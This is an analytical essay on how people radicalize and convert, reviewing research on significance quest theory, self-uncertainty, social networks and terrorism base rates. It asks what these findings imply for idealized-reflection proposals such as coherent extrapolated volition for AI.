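# How people reason their way into extremism, and what it implies for idealized reflection

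## What are radicalization and conversion, and what would it mean for reflection to go wrong?

Radicalization is a change in beliefs, feelings or behaviour that increasingly justifies violence or extreme sacrifice for a group or cause. Psychologists and sociologists study it mostly to help prevent attacks. It also bears on the philosophical question of whether people who think longer about what they value end up with better values. Some philosophers hold that a person's true values are the ones they would have after much more reflection, and one well-known proposal for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rests on a similar idea. People who join violent causes often describe their own path as reflection of this kind.

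Daniel is an invented example who combines features that recur in the research. He is a twenty-one-year-old student who moves to a new city soon after his father dies. He is lonely and has time to read. Footage of civilians killed in a distant war upsets him, and a classmate invites him to a discussion group about it. The members read history and political theory and challenge one another's arguments. Daniel loses these arguments for some months, then starts to win them. He drops old friends who find the subject tiresome. By the second year he is certain that only one movement understands the war, that everyone outside it is a dupe or an accomplice, and that killing accomplices is a duty. If a reporter asked what had happened to him, he would say that he followed the argument where it led, and he would not mention his father or the classmate.

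Real groups have produced similar paths. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko 2017) summarizes the four stages that Quintan Wiktorowicz described in his 2002 study of al-Muhajiroun, a British Islamist group. A personal crisis or grievance opens someone to new ideas. Ties to activists bring him into the group, where he comes to accept its leader as the one legitimate interpreter of Islam. The leader teaches that salvation depends on supporting jihad, so taking risks for the cause becomes a rational choice. That last step follows from the premises he has accepted, and the problem is in the earlier stages that led him to accept them.

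### The terms

The definition of radicalization above follows *Mechanisms of Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2008), which treats radicalization as a matter of degree and traces it more to conflict between groups than to individual psychology. Official definitions can be looser. In 2005 the European Union defined radicalization as embracing opinions that could lead to terrorism. In *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021) object that this does not specify which opinions.

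*Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism* (Wood and Hales, 2024) defines extremism as a belief, attitude, intention or behaviour that departs from a population's norms and serves some strong motive, typically a desire for social or political change. Extremism in this sense comes in degrees, and because it is relative to a population's norms, an extreme view need not be mistaken. Support for interracial marriage was extreme in the United States in 1800 and is ordinary there now. Reflection would have little value if it never led anyone to an unusual conclusion.

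Fanaticism is a narrower term and does imply a fault. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines it by certainty that is not open to revision, a division of the world into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and willingness to use any means. Daniel meets all three conditions. Fanatics can govern a state, whereas "extremist" usually suggests someone on the margins. Strong conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic. The essay gives the example of Martin Luther King Jr., whose views were radical for his time but who stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence.

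A high-control group regulates its members' time, relationships, information and beliefs. The everyday word is "cult", but people who use it have often judged a group's doctrine before looking at how the group works. Conversion means adopting a worldview along with the identity and relationships that go with it, and deconversion means giving them up. Neither requires violence. A woman who leaves a secular family for a contemplative order converts without radicalizing, while a soldier in a civil war may come to accept atrocities without changing his religion, friends or politics. Daniel radicalized and converted at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the arguments or his new life persuaded him.

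### Opinion and action

Daniel has not hurt anyone, and he probably never will. McCauley and Moskalenko describe opinions and actions as two separate pyramids, with fewer people at each higher level. The opinion pyramid has people who do not care about a cause at the base, then sympathizers who believe in it but do not justify violence for it, then people who do justify violence, and at the top those who feel a personal moral duty to take it up. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through activists who stay within the law and radicals who break it, to terrorists, who break it by targeting civilians. People can skip levels going up or down, and a person's level in one pyramid does not determine their level in the other.

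McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them. In polls, at least 5 percent of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified, which McCauley and Moskalenko project to about 50,000 adults in each country. They put the number who act at perhaps hundreds. Wolfowicz and colleagues also put the share who turn to violence below 1 percent, but they rely on McCauley and Moskalenko here, so the agreement adds little. Lack of opportunity explains part of the gap between belief and action. Humam al-Balawi wrote jihadist posts for months but did not act until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He went on to bomb a CIA base in Afghanistan.

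It is less settled how often people act without holding radical beliefs. McCauley and Moskalenko hold that many people join extremist groups for revenge, status, escape or love of someone already in the group. Wolfowicz and colleagues think radical beliefs probably underlie almost all terrorist acts, and point to strong correlations between attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Both could be right, because a man who joins for a friend's sake may pick up the beliefs after joining but before his first attack.

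The opinion pyramid matters more to people interested in reflection than it does to the police. In ordinary life, most radical opinions are harmless because the people who hold them don't act on them. A procedure that worked out people's considered values and gave them to a powerful machine could remove that protection, because the machine would act on those values.

### What the evidence can support

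Terrorism is so rare that even a real cause of it can be almost useless for prediction. *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate* (Sageman, 2021) estimates that Western countries produce about 3 new "global neojihadis" per 100 million people a year. Contact with extremist propaganda, a plausible risk factor, is far more common. In *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020), 19.6 percent of the 706 people asked directly in Britain, the United States and Western Europe said they had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda.

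Suppose, generously, that every new terrorist comes from that fifth of the population. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a person with the factor becomes a terrorist is

P(terrorist | factor) = P(factor | terrorist) × P(terrorist) ÷ P(factor)

which gives 1 × 0.00000003 ÷ 0.196, or about 1 in 6.5 million a year. The factor has multiplied the risk by 1 ÷ 0.196, roughly five, and no factor that common could multiply it by more. Holding extremist views, which 4.3 percent of the same respondents admitted, does better and still gets only to about 1 in 1.4 million. The figures come from different populations, and the survey drew on an unrepresentative online panel, but an error of tenfold would leave the conclusion standing.

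Even a much more accurate profile would flag mostly innocent people. The Intercept (2017) reproduced Sageman's example of a profile that catches every terrorist and wrongly flags only 1 percent of other people. If police applied it to 25 million Muslims in the West, they would arrest all 22 terrorists who emerge in a year, along with 250,000 innocent people.

Because terrorists are rare, researchers mostly start with known ones and look back for what their life stories share. To tell whether a shared feature matters, they also need to study people who had it and stayed peaceful. Few studies do this. Clemmow and colleagues cite a systematic review of the field that found six studies with control groups, and the review *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour* found nine papers that compared rates of mental health difficulties in terrorists and non-terrorists. Clemmow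 and colleagues compared their survey of 2,108 members of the public with records of 125 terrorists who had acted alone. The terrorists more often had criminal convictions and a diagnosed mental disorder, but the public reported more recent stresses (an average of 5.3 against 3.2), including deaths in the family and being ignored by someone important. Such comparisons can undermine plausible explanations like Daniel's bereavement, since other bereaved students joined nothing.

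Even that comparison is uneven, because the public answered for themselves while information about the terrorists' lives came from court papers and news reports. Journalists seldom report details such as a broken promise in a bomber's past. Interviews with former members would fill some of the gaps but introduce a different distortion, because people who have changed their minds describe the change from their current point of view.

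Most other studies are surveys. Wolfowicz and colleagues pooled 127 of them. These mainly questioned people at a single point in time, so they cannot establish whether a factor came before or after the radical attitude. The team found data on attitudes for 101 factors but data on behaviour for only 33, and most of the correlations were small. Researchers now separate these outcomes. A more recent review, *Non-Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation*, sorts its results into attitudes, intentions and behaviours. But a stated intention to break the law for a cause is still a survey answer, not an observed action.

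Survey answers can also mislead. Clemmow and colleagues tried to get more candid answers with a method that hides individual responses inside a list, but it produced the impossible estimate that minus 40 percent of people had met extremists online. In *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from IDEA, a democracy institute at Ohio State University, an AI interviewer asked respondents what they had meant by their answers. Most of those who had endorsed political violence had misunderstood the question. Some took "force" to mean legal pressure, and others were thinking of foreign liberation struggles. The conversation also changed some opinions, so it was not a neutral measure. A study summarized by the Polarization Research Lab produced a median estimate of 2.9 percent support for political violence, compared with 18.5 percent in earlier surveys, and found that inattentive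 respondents inflate the number by answering at random or choosing extreme options. If similar errors inflate the 5 percent figure for suicide bombing, fewer people hold radical opinions than McCauley and Moskalenko suppose, and the share of them who act is larger than 1 percent.

These weaknesses matter more for some claims than for others. Low base rates make a police profile useless, but they are much less of a problem for the claim that a certain way of thinking *can* lead someone into fanaticism, since a few well-documented cases are enough to establish it. How often this happens mostly can't be determined from the present evidence.

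### Reflection as a standard for values

An idealization procedure is a specified way of improving a person's information, reasoning or character, and the values that result count as authoritative. Small cases show the appeal. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his request without helping him.

The example of Fred comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which extends the idea to all of humanity. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is his proposal that a very powerful AI should begin from what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". Knowing more covers cases like the diamond. Thinking faster covers cases where a person would find, and prefer, a better plan after another week on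 the problem. The clause about the people we wish we were lets the procedure discount desires that someone would rather not have. Yudkowsky included growing up together because he expected other people to be part of what makes us nicer, and he did not want to extrapolate the person who would emerge from deciding everything alone "in a padded cell".

"Coherent" means that the AI would act where these improved wishes agree and leave matters open where they diverge. Yudkowsky offered CEV as a starting point that humanity's extrapolated wishes could revise or replace. He warned that he might drop it within a year, but it survived. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, lists three ways to improve people's wishes: knowing more, considering more arguments, and knowing oneself better, with some added self-control. It also advises against making CEV the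 goal of anyone's first advanced AI, arguing that it is far too hard to get right.

Radicalization matters to all such proposals because it, too, changes a person's beliefs and values in a way the person endorses afterwards. Daniel would say that he knows more than he did and has become someone he respects. Self-ratification occurs when the person a process has produced approves of that process. Good education and successful indoctrination both lead to it, so we cannot use this approval to distinguish them. Defenders of CEV can reply that no recruiter supplies true and complete information, but *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that some fanatics might keep their values even with such information.

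### Three ways for reflection to fail

The simplest problem is that a person can reason carefully from false or one-sided information and reach a terrible conclusion. Better information is the remedy. If Daniel's group showed him only one side's dead, a fair-minded stranger who was shown the same evidence might have come to see the war as he does.

Bad reasoning is a failure to draw the right conclusions from the information one has. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. This is a rationalization, because Fred's real motive is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky argues that if Fred hated Steve less, he would be horrified at what he had planned. A clear view of his own motives would have helped Fred, even if more facts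 about Steve would not have.

In a variant of this case, Fred knows he hates Steve and thinks hatred is an excellent reason to kill. He has his facts straight and makes no mistake in logic. His reasoning is sound but starts from bad values, which more knowledge or intelligence would not correct. "Bad" is an outsider's judgment, since Fred's improved self may see no fault in these values. A philosopher who doubts that values can be true or false may hesitate to call this a failure of reflection.

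Real fanatics rarely fit either case neatly, and an observer who hears only the finished argument may be unable to tell one Fred from the other. It matters a great deal which kind is more common, because knowing more and thinking better should bring back fanatics who went wrong through their information or reasoning. Fanatics who started from values that survive scrutiny would stay as committed as before and become more capable.

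## Do the wish to matter and doubt about oneself drive people to extremism?

Fred's hidden motive for killing Steve was hatred. Psychologists who study extremism more often point to motives that most people would admit to, such as wanting respect or wanting to know where they belong. Significance quest theory traces extremism to the wish to matter, and uncertainty-identity theory traces it to doubt about who one is. If either theory is right, people can commit to a cause for reasons that have little to do with whether its claims are true, and rechecking the arguments would not reveal those reasons.

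### The wish to matter

In *Significance-Quest Theory*, Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues (2022) define the need for significance as the desire to matter to and be respected by the people whose opinion one cares about. They distinguish it from self-esteem, since a civil rights leader in the 1960s might think well of himself even though his society saw little worth in him. They assume that everyone has this need, some much more strongly than others, and that it often stays in the background, as hunger does after a meal.

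Something has to activate the wish to matter. One trigger is loss, when a person or their group suffers rejection, failure or humiliation. The other is the chance of a gain. Kruglanski and colleagues think that research on terrorism has looked almost entirely at grievance and humiliation. As an example of gain, they offer Marwan Abu Abeida, a twenty-year-old Iraqi militant who volunteered to become a suicide bomber after months as an ordinary fighter. He told a reporter from *Time* that the day he heard he was on the list was the happiest of his life.

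The wish to stay alive, keep a job or avoid hurting people normally limits what someone will do to win respect. The need for respect becomes dangerous when it outweighs these concerns, because the person then starts to consider things he would once have ruled out. Wood and Hales illustrate this with an overwhelming need for money, which may lead someone to take a dangerous job, neglect his friends and finally rob a bank.

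Craving respect does not by itself lead to violence, since a person could also seek respect through medicine or marathon running. The "3N" model (need, narrative and network) is meant to explain why some people choose violence. The need is the craving for respect. The narrative is a shared story about which actions earn respect, and the network is the set of people who accept the story and reward those who live up to it. What counts as an achievement depends on the company a person keeps, whereas nobody has to learn that food relieves hunger. Daniel's discussion group gave him a story in which defending the victims of a distant war was the finest thing anyone could do, and its members respected him more as he got better at telling it.

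### Doubt about oneself

The social psychologist Michael Hogg (2014) argues that being unsure who they are makes people uncomfortable, because they cannot easily predict how others will treat them or decide how to act. They look for ways to reduce this doubt, and belonging to a group is an effective one. People have a rough idea of what a typical member of their group thinks and does, and when they come to see themselves as members, they adjust their own opinions and behavior to match. The other members share that idea, so they confirm that the newcomer's opinions and behavior are right.

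Some groups relieve doubt about oneself better than others. Psychologists use the word entitativity for how much a group seems like a single, sharply bounded unit with clear rules. A regiment has far more of it than the regular customers of a café. Hogg predicts that people in doubt will prefer highly entitative groups and that some will go as far as "totalist" ones, which have rigid structures, directive leaders and no tolerance for dissent.

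The features of a group that outsiders find oppressive are useful to people who are unsure of themselves. A sharp boundary makes clear who belongs, strict rules make clear what to do, and a commanding leader decides what the rules mean. Dissent is unwelcome because it shows members that their shared identity is less clear than they had thought. In one study that Hogg describes, employees ordinarily preferred a less autocratic leader, but those who felt unsure of themselves preferred the more autocratic one.

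Doubt does not always lead to extremism. In *Uncertainty, Group Identification and Intergroup Behavior*, Hogg (2024) writes that people with enough money, education and friends to deal with uncertainty can find it exciting, while people without them find it threatening. He expects extremism mainly where the doubt is threatening and long-lasting and a person's whole sense of self rests on one identity. Someone who is a nurse, a sister and a chess player has several identities to rely on. Hogg acknowledges that nobody has directly tested how doubt and resources combine. He also thinks strict groups limit their own appeal, because people they never fully accept get little relief from doubt by joining.

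On this account, the feeling of having finally understood comes partly from belonging to a group. Daniel might have felt the same clarity in an equally strict group with the opposite view of the war, so his clarity is not evidence that his own group is right.

### Where the two theories disagree

Both theories fit Daniel, so it is worth looking for cases that only one of them fits. Kruglanski and colleagues would absorb Hogg's theory into theirs, because they treat self-uncertainty as one form of significance loss, alongside failure and the fear of death. But someone can be respected and still be unsure who they are.

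If the only group open to someone has a clear identity but low status, a wish for respect should lead them to keep some distance from it, and a wish for clarity should lead them to embrace it. Hogg cites experiments from 2005 in which people in low-status groups identified strongly with those groups when they felt uncertain. He infers that being sure of who one is can matter more than seeing oneself favourably. A defender of significance quest theory could answer that a low-status group often has its own standards, by which its members rank high.

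The reverse case is a young man who knows exactly who he is and sees a chance of glory. Significance quest theory predicts that an extremist cause could attract him, while uncertainty-identity theory gives no reason to expect it. The theories also differ on loose movements. An online forum that celebrates lone attackers offers a heroic story and an audience to people who want to matter, but it has no clear membership or rules, so it should do little for people who want to know who they are.

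The remedies differ as well. If extremists want significance, any respected role, or even a solitary achievement, might replace the role they have. If they want clarity about who they are, they need another group with a definite identity, or several separate identities, so that they can doubt one and still be sure of the others.

This matters for reflection because questioning one's values for a long time itself creates self-uncertainty. If Hogg is right, people who cannot cope with the discomfort may end it by adopting somebody else's answers, and more thorough questioning would increase the temptation. Kruglanski's theory raises a different worry, that people will reach whatever conclusions earn their companions' respect.

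### Experiments on self-uncertainty

*Uncertainty, entitativity, and group identification* (Hogg, Sherman and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on the appeal of entitative groups, meaning groups that seem like a unified whole. The first, a field experiment, asked 114 people how entitative their own political party seemed and prompted some of them to feel unsure of themselves. Committed members may simply see their party as more unified, so the second experiment put 89 people into new laboratory groups whose members never interacted, and varied how entitative each group appeared. In both experiments, people identified most strongly with their group when they felt uncertain and the group was highly entitative. The samples were small, and attachment to a political party or a laboratory group is very different from terrorism.

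Hogg reports that in other experiments, self-uncertainty made students identify more strongly with an extremist student group and support more radical protests by it. Palestinian Muslims who were more uncertain about themselves were more likely to support suicide bombing, and Israeli Jews who were more uncertain about themselves were more likely to support aggressive military action. The link was stronger in people whose national identity was central to them. Hogg concedes that the theory needs more studies of terrorists and violent gangs, which are very hard to carry out.

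Choi and Hogg (2020), in *Self-uncertainty and group identification*, pooled 35 studies with 4,657 participants. They report correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. In studies that dealt with self-uncertainty directly, its average correlation with how strongly people identified with their group was 0.14, which accounts for 2 percent of the variation. Studies that used indirect methods gave 0.23. The strongest correlation, −0.26, came from studies of uncertainty about a social identity.

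The negative correlation means that the more uncertain people identified less with their group. This is consistent with Hogg's theory, which predicts that people pull away from groups that have become vague. Social identity uncertainty is doubt about what one's group stands for, and so about oneself as a member. A man who no longer knows what it means to be a socialist has good reason to feel unsure of himself, but socialism can do little to relieve that feeling. The result still rules out the simple rule that more doubt produces more attachment.

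The timing of the measurement may also affect the results. If belonging removes doubt, the most committed members will be the least uncertain when surveyed, even if doubt made them join. This could be why studies that measured uncertainty averaged −0.13 while those that induced it averaged 0.17. The second figure is the better guide to cause and effect, and it implies that uncertainty accounts for about 3 percent of the variation.

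### Wanting to matter and feeling small

The evidence on significance has a similar complication. *Significance Quest* (Da Silva, Trottier and colleagues, 2024) combined 42 studies and found that violent extremism was strongly associated with the quest for significance, moderately with narrative and network, and weakly with need. "Need" is the state that is supposed to set off the quest, and researchers have mostly looked for it in experiences of loss. Extremism is therefore linked more closely to striving to matter than to having lost significance.

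*The significance quest theory and the 3N model*, the same team's systematic review of 84 studies, finds much the same weakness. It counts 74 results in line with the theory's predictions and 29 against them. The links between losing significance and extremism, and between losing significance and accepting a radical narrative, were among the least consistent. Results for the quest for significance itself were more consistent.

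Wood and Hales looked at a wider range of needs. They pooled 248 results from 75 samples (30,082 people) on four groups of needs: belonging, self-esteem, reputation and self-actualization, a loose category that includes the need for closure. Overall, these needs were not significantly associated with extremism. Wood and Hales then separated studies of whether people's needs were satisfied from studies of how much people desired to satisfy them. For example, "I feel like an outsider" is about satisfaction, while "I want other people to accept me" is about desire. People whose needs were more satisfied were slightly less extreme (r = −0.09), and people with a stronger desire to satisfy their needs were more extreme (r = 0.21). These correlations correspond to about 1 percent and 4 percent of the variation in extremism.

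A lack of respect may matter only to people who badly want respect, which would fit significance quest theory. But extremism could also produce the desire that is supposed to cause it. Kruglanski and colleagues describe Polish environmentalists who camped in a forest and chained themselves to logging machines. These activists reported more pride and a greater sense of meaning than others who only attended demonstrations or gave money. Personality is another possible explanation, since people who score high on the team's scale of significance-seeking also tend to score high on ambition and narcissism.

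The best evidence for the role of lost significance comes from studies of narrower questions. Kruglanski and colleagues cite a study of people who had committed ideological crimes in the United States. Those who had failed at work, suffered rejection or been abused were more likely to have used violence. Because all of them were already offenders, the study bears on why some radicals turn violent but provides little evidence about how they came to their beliefs. In an experiment, American students who recalled a humiliation then endorsed their own party's more extreme values more strongly, whether they were Democrats or Republicans. Among detained members of a Sri Lankan terrorist organization, those who felt less significant supported armed struggle more strongly.

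### A competition between risk factors

A motive studied on its own can seem important only because it is correlated with something else that matters. Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, tried to address this by testing twelve factors against each other. They took the strongest known correlates of willingness to use violence from the review by Wolfowicz and colleagues, and surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries. In most countries the respondents supported the governing party, and in the others they were Muslims or Hindus answering about their religion.

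Three statistical methods identified the same three factors: moral neutralization (justifying violence to oneself so that it no longer seems wrong), obsessive passion (feeling unable to control one's commitment to a cause) and perceived discrimination (the sense that others treat one's group unfairly). In comparisons of people within the same country, their coefficients were 0.42, 0.29 and 0.24 respectively. Identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with the group, had the highest correlation in the earlier review (0.52), but it added much less once the model included the other factors. The researchers also questioned 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons. Moral neutralization and obsessive passion were again associated with violent intentions, while the result for perceived discrimination was weaker and uncertain.

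The twelve factors did not include significance loss, the quest for significance or self-uncertainty, so this comparison did not test them. Bélanger and colleagues interpret obsessive passion as the need in the 3N model and moral neutralization as the narrative. *The role of moral identity in ideological obsession and violent extremism* (Bélanger, Snook and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this. It describes obsessive passion as tied to a person's self-worth, and cites earlier work in which raising the self-worth of obsessively passionate people lowered their support for violence. In another study, peaceful messages made such people more supportive of violence, but this effect was weaker if they had first affirmed their self-worth.

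The interpretation still goes beyond the evidence. One of the survey's statements about passion reads "I have almost an obsessive feeling for being involved in" the party or religion. A person could agree out of love for the cause, or out of habit, without wanting anyone's respect. Hogg could also cite that answer as support for his own theory, since he expects extremism from people whose whole sense of self comes from a single identity.

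The three strongest predictors also have an advantage that comes mostly from how the survey measured them. Moral neutralization includes agreement that some fighting is all right, and the outcome includes willingness to attack opponents physically, so the two overlap. Average scores were also low for all three predictors and for violent intentions. Respondents who click at random will score above average on all of these scales, which alone creates correlations between them. The survey had one attention check near the start, which may miss people who lose interest later. Like most earlier surveys, this one also cannot show whether the justifications or the violent intentions came first.

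### Do setbacks change people's views?

In *Life events and change in support for political violence*, Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 9,385 American adults in 2022 and again in 2023, and asked which of 18 life events had happened to them in between. Support for political violence did not change for 65.9 percent of them, fell for 19.9 percent and rose for 14.2 percent.

After the researchers adjusted for people's backgrounds and for the other events, only two of the 18 events were associated with a change in support for violence. People who had given up on politics became slightly more supportive, and people whose finances had improved became slightly less so. With 18 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, about one such result would be expected by chance.

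The setbacks that significance quest theory would emphasize made little difference. Losing a job or working hours went with a rise of 0.18 when the researchers adjusted only for background. When they also adjusted for the other events, the rise fell to 0.11 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. (A rise of 0.6 to 0.7 on this scale corresponds to about 8 points out of a possible 118, so even 0.18 is small.) Worsening finances made no detectable difference. Neither did the serious illness or death of someone close, which is further reason to doubt that Daniel's bereavement explains much. Only people who had been through five or more events stood out, with a rise of 0.19 compared with people who had been through none. They were also far more likely than others to have lost work or been arrested.

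A defender of the theory can point out that the survey recorded events, not humiliation. A man who loses his job along with half the town may not feel it as a personal failure, while a friend's remark can hurt for years. The 3N model also requires a violent narrative and a supporting network, which most Americans lack. But the survey can partly test this defence, because some respondents had already said in 2022 that violence was usually or always justified for at least one political purpose, and so had something like the narrative. Losing a job made no detectable difference to them either.

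### Is "wanting to matter" too broad to refute?

It is hard to say what would count against the idea that extremists want to matter. Kruglanski and colleagues count belonging, competence, autonomy and status all as forms of significance. In their theory, either loss or opportunity can set off the quest for significance, and the quest can end in murder or in charity. If one route fails, they predict that people will try another. Some of their evidence is also open to other explanations. In one experiment, people who failed at a task described themselves as more interdependent with others. Kruglanski and colleagues consider this strong support, but it could equally well support a theory about loneliness.

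They reply that breadth is a strength, because one motive that ties together findings from many separate lines of research is simpler than a long list of motives. They also appeal to the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of empirical content, on which a theory that explains more can be contradicted by more observations. This is a good answer only if the theory rules out some possible observations in every area it covers.

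Kruglanski and colleagues predict that frustrated people will conform more closely to whatever their circle values, whereas an older view held that frustration makes people aggressive. In an experiment they describe, Dutch adults rated how much their family and friends valued volunteering, and the researchers then kept some of them from reaching a goal. The frustrated participants whose family and friends valued volunteering were the most willing to help refugees. In an American version, participants read that college-educated Americans either supported or opposed military intervention in Syria, and frustration made them more likely to voice whichever view they had read. If frustration had increased support for intervention in both conditions, that would have counted against the theory.

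The bare claim that people want to matter may be impossible to refute, but the 3N model makes predictions that can fail, and they did fail in the 29 contrary results. The measurements are a more serious weakness. Da Silva and colleagues found that the results depended on how researchers measured or induced the variables, but not on whom they sampled. Researchers have used a remembered humiliation, sexual guilt, expected unemployment and failure at a task as forms of significance loss. With so many options, a defender of the model can always blame a contrary result on the measure.

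Kruglanski and colleagues have proposed a stricter account. They predict that how much significance a person gains or loses from an event depends on how highly the group ranks the value at stake, how united the group is about it, and how long the effect will last. They said these predictions were still untested in 2022. A study that fixed these quantities in advance and measured self-uncertainty in the same people could show either theory to be wrong.

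## Do people join friends first and adopt the beliefs later?

Daniel knew and liked a member of the discussion group before he shared any of its opinions. The 3N model counts ties like this as one of three ingredients of extremism. Many sociologists think people grow attached to members of a group first and only later adopt the group's beliefs. If that is the usual order, then when Daniel says he followed the argument where it led, he leaves out the important part this friendship may have played.

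### A seven-step model

The best-known version of this claim comes from *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965), a study of a tiny religious group on the West Coast that was the first American branch of the Unification Church. Its members believed that Sun Myung Moon, a Korean, was the new messiah and that God would restore the world to the condition of Eden by 1967. The study draws on more than a year of observation inside the group and on interviews with converts, their families and workmates, and people who had taken an interest but never joined.

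They concluded that someone converts only after meeting a series of conditions, which work like a funnel because each one leaves fewer candidates. A convert must:

1. feel an acute and lasting gap between the life they have and the life they want;
2. think about such problems in religious terms, rather than psychiatric or political ones;
3. have become a religious seeker, dissatisfied with ordinary churches;
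4. meet the group at a turning point, such as a move, a lost job or the end of college;
5. have or form an emotional bond with at least one member;
6. have no outside ties strong enough to interfere;
7. spend time with members every day.

People who met only the first six conditions became "verbal converts", who sincerely professed the doctrine but did little about it. Daily contact turned them into full-time workers for the cause. One woman held out for 11 months before moving into the group's communal house. Within two months, she had gone from lukewarm belief to total dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary.

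Converts often formed these bonds while they still doubted the doctrine. The missionary who brought the movement to America recalled feeling spiritually at one with Moon's followers in Korea while she could not accept their message intellectually. Lester, a graduate student and the most intellectual of the American converts, still had objections weeks after he had turned his life over to her. Lofland and Stark wrote that final conversion "was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

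Belief could also fade after a tie broke. A newly married student grew close to Lester and the missionary and began to adopt their views, but his wife was embarrassed by the group's meetings. One night he announced in tears that he was leaving, although he still thought the message was probably true, and he took months to stop believing it.

Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of the 21 people who had converted by mid-1963. All 15 fitted the model, but this is weak confirmation because Lofland and Stark had built the model from the same people. Lofland later maintained that he had never meant the model for wider use, as Breschel notes in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*.

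### Which steps hold up elsewhere?

David Snow spent a year and a half as a nominal member of Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement. In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) combined his observations with a random sample of members' testimonies from the movement's newspaper. They rejected five of the model's seven conditions for conversion, keeping only the bond with a member and the intensive contact. Of the 330 converts whose testimonies had enough detail, 58 percent had joined through friends and 24 percent through relatives.

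Their reasons for dropping the condition about personal problems also apply to theories of lost significance. Converts recalled about three problems each from their earlier lives, but Americans in general had reported similar troubles in surveys. Some converts had noticed their problems only after joining. One young man had thought he was "pretty cool" until some weeks of chanting convinced him that he had been "a total loser". An extremist who remembers years of humiliation may also have come to see those years that way only after joining.

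Snow and Phillips also found that many converts kept their outside friends and got on better with their families. The movement taught members to blame themselves for quarrels and regarded every relative as a possible recruit. Snow and Phillips suspected that converts need to cut outside ties mainly when a group lives communally or has a bad reputation. According to *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*, a movement that recruits only isolated people grows slowly, because such people have few friends to bring with them.

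In 1980 Stark and another sociologist, William Bainbridge, reported that Mormon missionaries who knocked on strangers' doors won about one convert per thousand calls. When the first meeting took place in the home of a Mormon friend or relative, about half of those contacted converted. The 500-fold difference is hard to interpret because of how such meetings come about. The blog post *Networks and religion: ties that bind* (2014) describes advice to ordinary Mormons to befriend people first and bring up religion later. A member who follows the advice will arrange a meeting with missionaries only once a friend seems interested, so the people who come are already the most likely to convert.

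People do not always join through friends. *Sects & Stats* (Lewis 2014) presents data on several new religions in which social networks were not the main point of first contact, and finds that recruitment patterns change as a movement ages. Recruits to one UFO group almost never had close ties with members before they joined. Snow and Phillips replied that these recruits had not really converted, since they had held the group's general outlook for years. This reply risks making their own position untestable, because if anyone who joins without friends counts as having believed already, no case could show that friendship is unnecessary.

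Snow and Machalek (1983), in *The Convert as a Social Type*, object to treating membership as proof of conversion, because members of the same group differ greatly in commitment. Befriending, joining and believing are separate events, and the evidence that friends lead people to join is much better than the evidence about when they come to believe.

### Friends and relatives of jihadists

Marc Sageman, the former CIA officer cited earlier, brought this idea into research on terrorism. His book on al-Qaeda and its allies drew on the biographies of 172 men, a sample he later expanded to about 400. In *Understanding Terror Networks*, an essay on the larger sample, Sageman (2004) reports that 68 percent either had friends already in the jihad or joined with a group of friends. Another 20 percent had close relatives in it. Most of the remaining 12 percent were followers of two Indonesian clerics.

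Seventy percent of Sageman's sample had joined while living outside the country where they grew up. In his account, these were mostly educated men who became homesick abroad and went to mosques to find company. They rented apartments together, partly because it was easier to keep Muslim dietary rules in a group, and their shared life cut them off from other people. If preachers at the mosque advocated violence, the whole group might take it up. Sageman found that few had been very religious before joining, and he found no recruiters.

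Family seems to have mattered more in Southeast Asia. In *Connecting Terrorist Networks*, Magouirk, Atran and Sageman (2008) traced the militant minority within the Indonesia-based group Jemaah Islamiyah who carried out attacks between 2000 and 2005. They found that kinship was important and that radical religious schools had an important but limited role.

Sageman's 68 percent combines two situations in which friendship comes before belief. A man whose friend is already a jihadist can pick up a finished set of beliefs from him. Five friends who radicalize together have nobody in the group to copy, so at least one of them must find the ideas elsewhere and persuade the others by arguing for them.

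The data also have gaps. In *Jihadi terrorists in Europe*, Bakker (2006) applied Sageman's method to more than 200 other cases, but regrets that Sageman's book does not set out its data on the 172 men. Reviewing the book, Pinkley (2005) quotes Sageman's own warnings that his sources were often inconsistent and that the men he could find information about were unrepresentative. Pinkley also disputes Sageman's claim about recruiters. Sageman describes experienced fighters in cities such as London and Hamburg who put newcomers in touch with the movement, and Pinkley considers this recruiting.

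### Friends who never join

Sageman called the lack of a control group the greatest limitation of his work. We can conclude little from his combined figure of 88 percent for friends and relatives without knowing how common such ties are among people who never joined.

In a hypothetical district of 10,000 young men, ten join a violent movement, and nine of the ten had a friend in it. If only 300 men in the district had such a friend, then 3 percent of them joined (9 out of 300), compared with about 0.01 percent of the rest (1 out of 9,700). Having a friend in the movement would multiply the risk nearly 300 times, although 97 percent of the men who had one would still stay out. But if 9,000 men had such a friend, the rate would be 0.1 percent in both groups, and the friendship would make no difference. A researcher who interviewed only the ten who joined would find in both cases that nine had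 a friend in the movement, and so couldn't tell the two cases apart.

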